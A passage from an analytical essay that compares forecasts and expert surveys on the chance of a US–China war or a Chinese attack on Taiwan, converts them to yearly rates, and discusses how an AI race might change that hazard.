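The forecasting site Metaculus pools volunteers' predictions on the question *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021). In mid-November 2025, the combined forecast of 575 people was 15 per cent, or about 1.8 per cent a year. After a year without such a war, the forecast should have fallen to about 13 per cent by December 2026 if nothing else had changed. Metaculus questions have their own rules for what counts as a war, which may not match the Correlates of War threshold.

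Metaculus's 15 per cent forecast for a war before 2035 is less solid than its 575 forecasters might suggest. In an earlier snapshot, with 433 forecasters, the figure was 9 per cent, with a spread from 5 to 20. A much smaller group put the chance of a war before 2050 at 15 per cent as well. Together, the two 15 per cent forecasts would imply no risk between 2035 and 2050.

In a third version, *US-China war before 2035?*, will_aldred (2024) asked for two forecasts, one if the United States said it would use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan and one if it did not. The 22 people who answered gave about 5 per cent in both cases. Forecasts on the same site, for the same war by the same date, therefore differed by a factor of three. The small size of the groups probably explains most of the difference, and the forecast with the most participants deserves the most weight.

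### Forecasts about Taiwan

Forecasts about Taiwan are more common, but they are about different events. Another Metaculus question, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), covers several dates. In mid-November 2025, forecasters gave an invasion a 10 per cent chance before 2028. Earlier that year, their forecasts were 20 per cent for 2028 and 41 per cent for 2035. On a related question, forecasters gave a full-scale blockade a 40 per cent chance before 2030 and a 70 per cent chance before 2035.

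Gamblers on the betting site Polymarket were slightly more worried. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks the site's prices, showed 13 per cent on 29 July 2026. The bet pays out if China starts an offensive to take control of any inhabited part of Taiwan's territory. Seizing an outlying island a few kilometres from China's coast would therefore count, even if the United States did not get involved.

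Prices like this one may also be too high. Someone who thought the true chance was 5 per cent could bet against an invasion at 87 cents for an expected payout of 95 cents. That is a profit of about 9 per cent over 17 months, or 6 per cent a year, which is not much for tying up money in a risky bet. Sceptics therefore have little reason to push a low price lower.

To turn the 13 per cent figure for Taiwan into a probability of a US–China war, a forecaster has to multiply it by several more probabilities. Suppose that 70 per cent of the offensives covered by the bet would target the main island, that the United States would fight in half of those, and that 90 per cent of the resulting wars would kill at least 1,000 soldiers. The result is about 4 per cent by the end of 2027. These three numbers are invented, and the chance that the United States would fight is the most important and the hardest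 to estimate. The result also leaves out wars that start somewhere other than Taiwan.

For *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) asked experts and forecasters how likely several events were before 2030. The group put the probability of a large-scale military conflict across the Taiwan Strait at 11 per cent, of China forcing another claimant off an outpost in the South China Sea at 15 per cent, and of a clash between China and the Philippines with at least 100 deaths at 11 per cent. It put the probability of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China at 1.3 per cent.

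In the model, a war over Taiwan affects the chance of nuclear use only by making the United States more likely to deploy nuclear weapons in the region. The chance of nuclear use is therefore 2.0 per cent if China takes Taiwan and 1.5 per cent if it tries and fails, not much higher than the 1.3 per cent overall. Only about a seventh of the modelled nuclear risk comes from futures in which China attacks Taiwan, which is hard to believe, since such a war could put American and Chinese forces in direct combat. The model should have either a higher nuclear risk during a war over Taiwan or a lower one without such a war.

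The next table converts the main forecasts to yearly rates. It treats the forecasts by Hu and colleagues as covering five years.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 2023, since revised | War between any great powers before 2050 | 33% | 1.6% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | US–China war before 2035 | 15% | 1.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 2025 | US–China nuclear exchange before 2030 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
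| Hu and colleagues | 2025 | Large conflict across the Taiwan Strait before 2030 | 11% | 2.3% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2028 | 10% | 5.0% |
| Polymarket | July 2026 | Offensive against any inhabited part of Taiwan by the end of 2027 | 13% | 9.8% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade of Taiwan before 2030 | 40% | 12% |

The yearly rates for Taiwan should not be extrapolated over a decade. The Polymarket rate would imply a 62 per cent chance of an offensive within ten years, but people betting on 2027 may be reacting to the attention given to that year and may expect less danger afterwards.

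### Expert surveys

Surveys often produce more alarming numbers, partly because they measure how many respondents expect a war rather than its yearly probability. In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, questioned 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50 per cent two years earlier. More than 40 per cent expected another world war, which the survey described as a conflict between great powers on several fronts.

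These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of a world war rose from 45 to 55 per cent, the share expecting one could rise from zero to 100 per cent. The rise from 50 to 70 per cent shows that experts have become more worried about Taiwan, but it can't be put into the hazard formula.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, did ask about likelihood, in a survey of more than six hundred American foreign-policy experts. CFR reports that they gave a crisis between China and Taiwan at least a 50 per cent chance of happening in 2026, but that they gave the same rating to 28 of the 30 scenarios. The rating is therefore little help in judging any one scenario, and it takes much less to cause a crisis than a war.

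### Adjusting for AI

AI's effect can be modelled as a change in the yearly probability of war. If that probability is 1 per cent, the chance of war within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If an AI race doubled the yearly probability for five of those years, the ten-year chance would be 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about 14 per cent. Tripling it for five years would give 18 per cent. Halving it for five years would give 7 per cent, which might happen if AI widened the American lead and China saw less hope of winning.

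A forecaster who is unsure of the effect should average the results, weighting each by its probability. If there is a 20 per cent chance that AI doubles the hazard for five years and an 80 per cent chance that it changes nothing, the ten-year risk is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 9.6, or about 10.5 per cent. The possibility of a doubled hazard therefore raises the forecast by less than a percentage point, though it may still deserve serious attention.

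Multiplying the yearly risk of war assumes that AI makes existing disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, proportionally more dangerous, while adding to it assumes that AI creates a separate route to war, such as an attack on data centres. Doubling a yearly risk of 1 per cent gives the same result as adding 1 point, but the two methods diverge at higher starting rates. If the yearly risk starts at 3 per cent, doubling it for five years raises the ten-year risk from 26 to 37 per cent, while adding 1 point for the same five years raises it to 30 per cent.

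None of the historical counts can supply the multiplier, because no great powers have yet gone through a transition in which one might gain a decisive lead through AI. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, a single case that lasted four years. New data will not help soon either. Even if the yearly hazard without AI were known to be exactly 1 per cent, it would take roughly 900 years of observation to have a four-in-five chance of detecting, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that AI had doubled it.

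The 75 per cent already includes whatever danger railways, steel battleships and aircraft added, because all three changed the balance of power during the periods on Harvard's list. The multiplier should therefore cover only the ways in which AI is worse than those technologies, such as a faster shift in power or greater difficulty in seeing what a rival has built.

Survey answers could also inform the adjustment, but they have problems of their own. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 118 AI researchers and 396 American voters how likely an AI arms race was to cause "a direct military conflict between the two countries' armed forces". This is close to the added risk that a forecaster needs, but the question covered "the next decade or two", so an answer of 20 per cent could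 mean 2.2 per cent a year or half that. It also set no minimum number of deaths. The researchers were experts in machine learning, not in war, and only about 1 in 67 of those invited took part. Across all eighteen AI risks in the survey, the voters gave higher probabilities than the researchers did.

The adjustment for AI also depends on the starting figure. It makes sense for a rate based on past wars, but the Metaculus forecasters already knew about the AI race when they gave 15 per cent, and Clare lists AI among the reasons for concern. Doubling either figure to allow for AI would count part of the danger twice.
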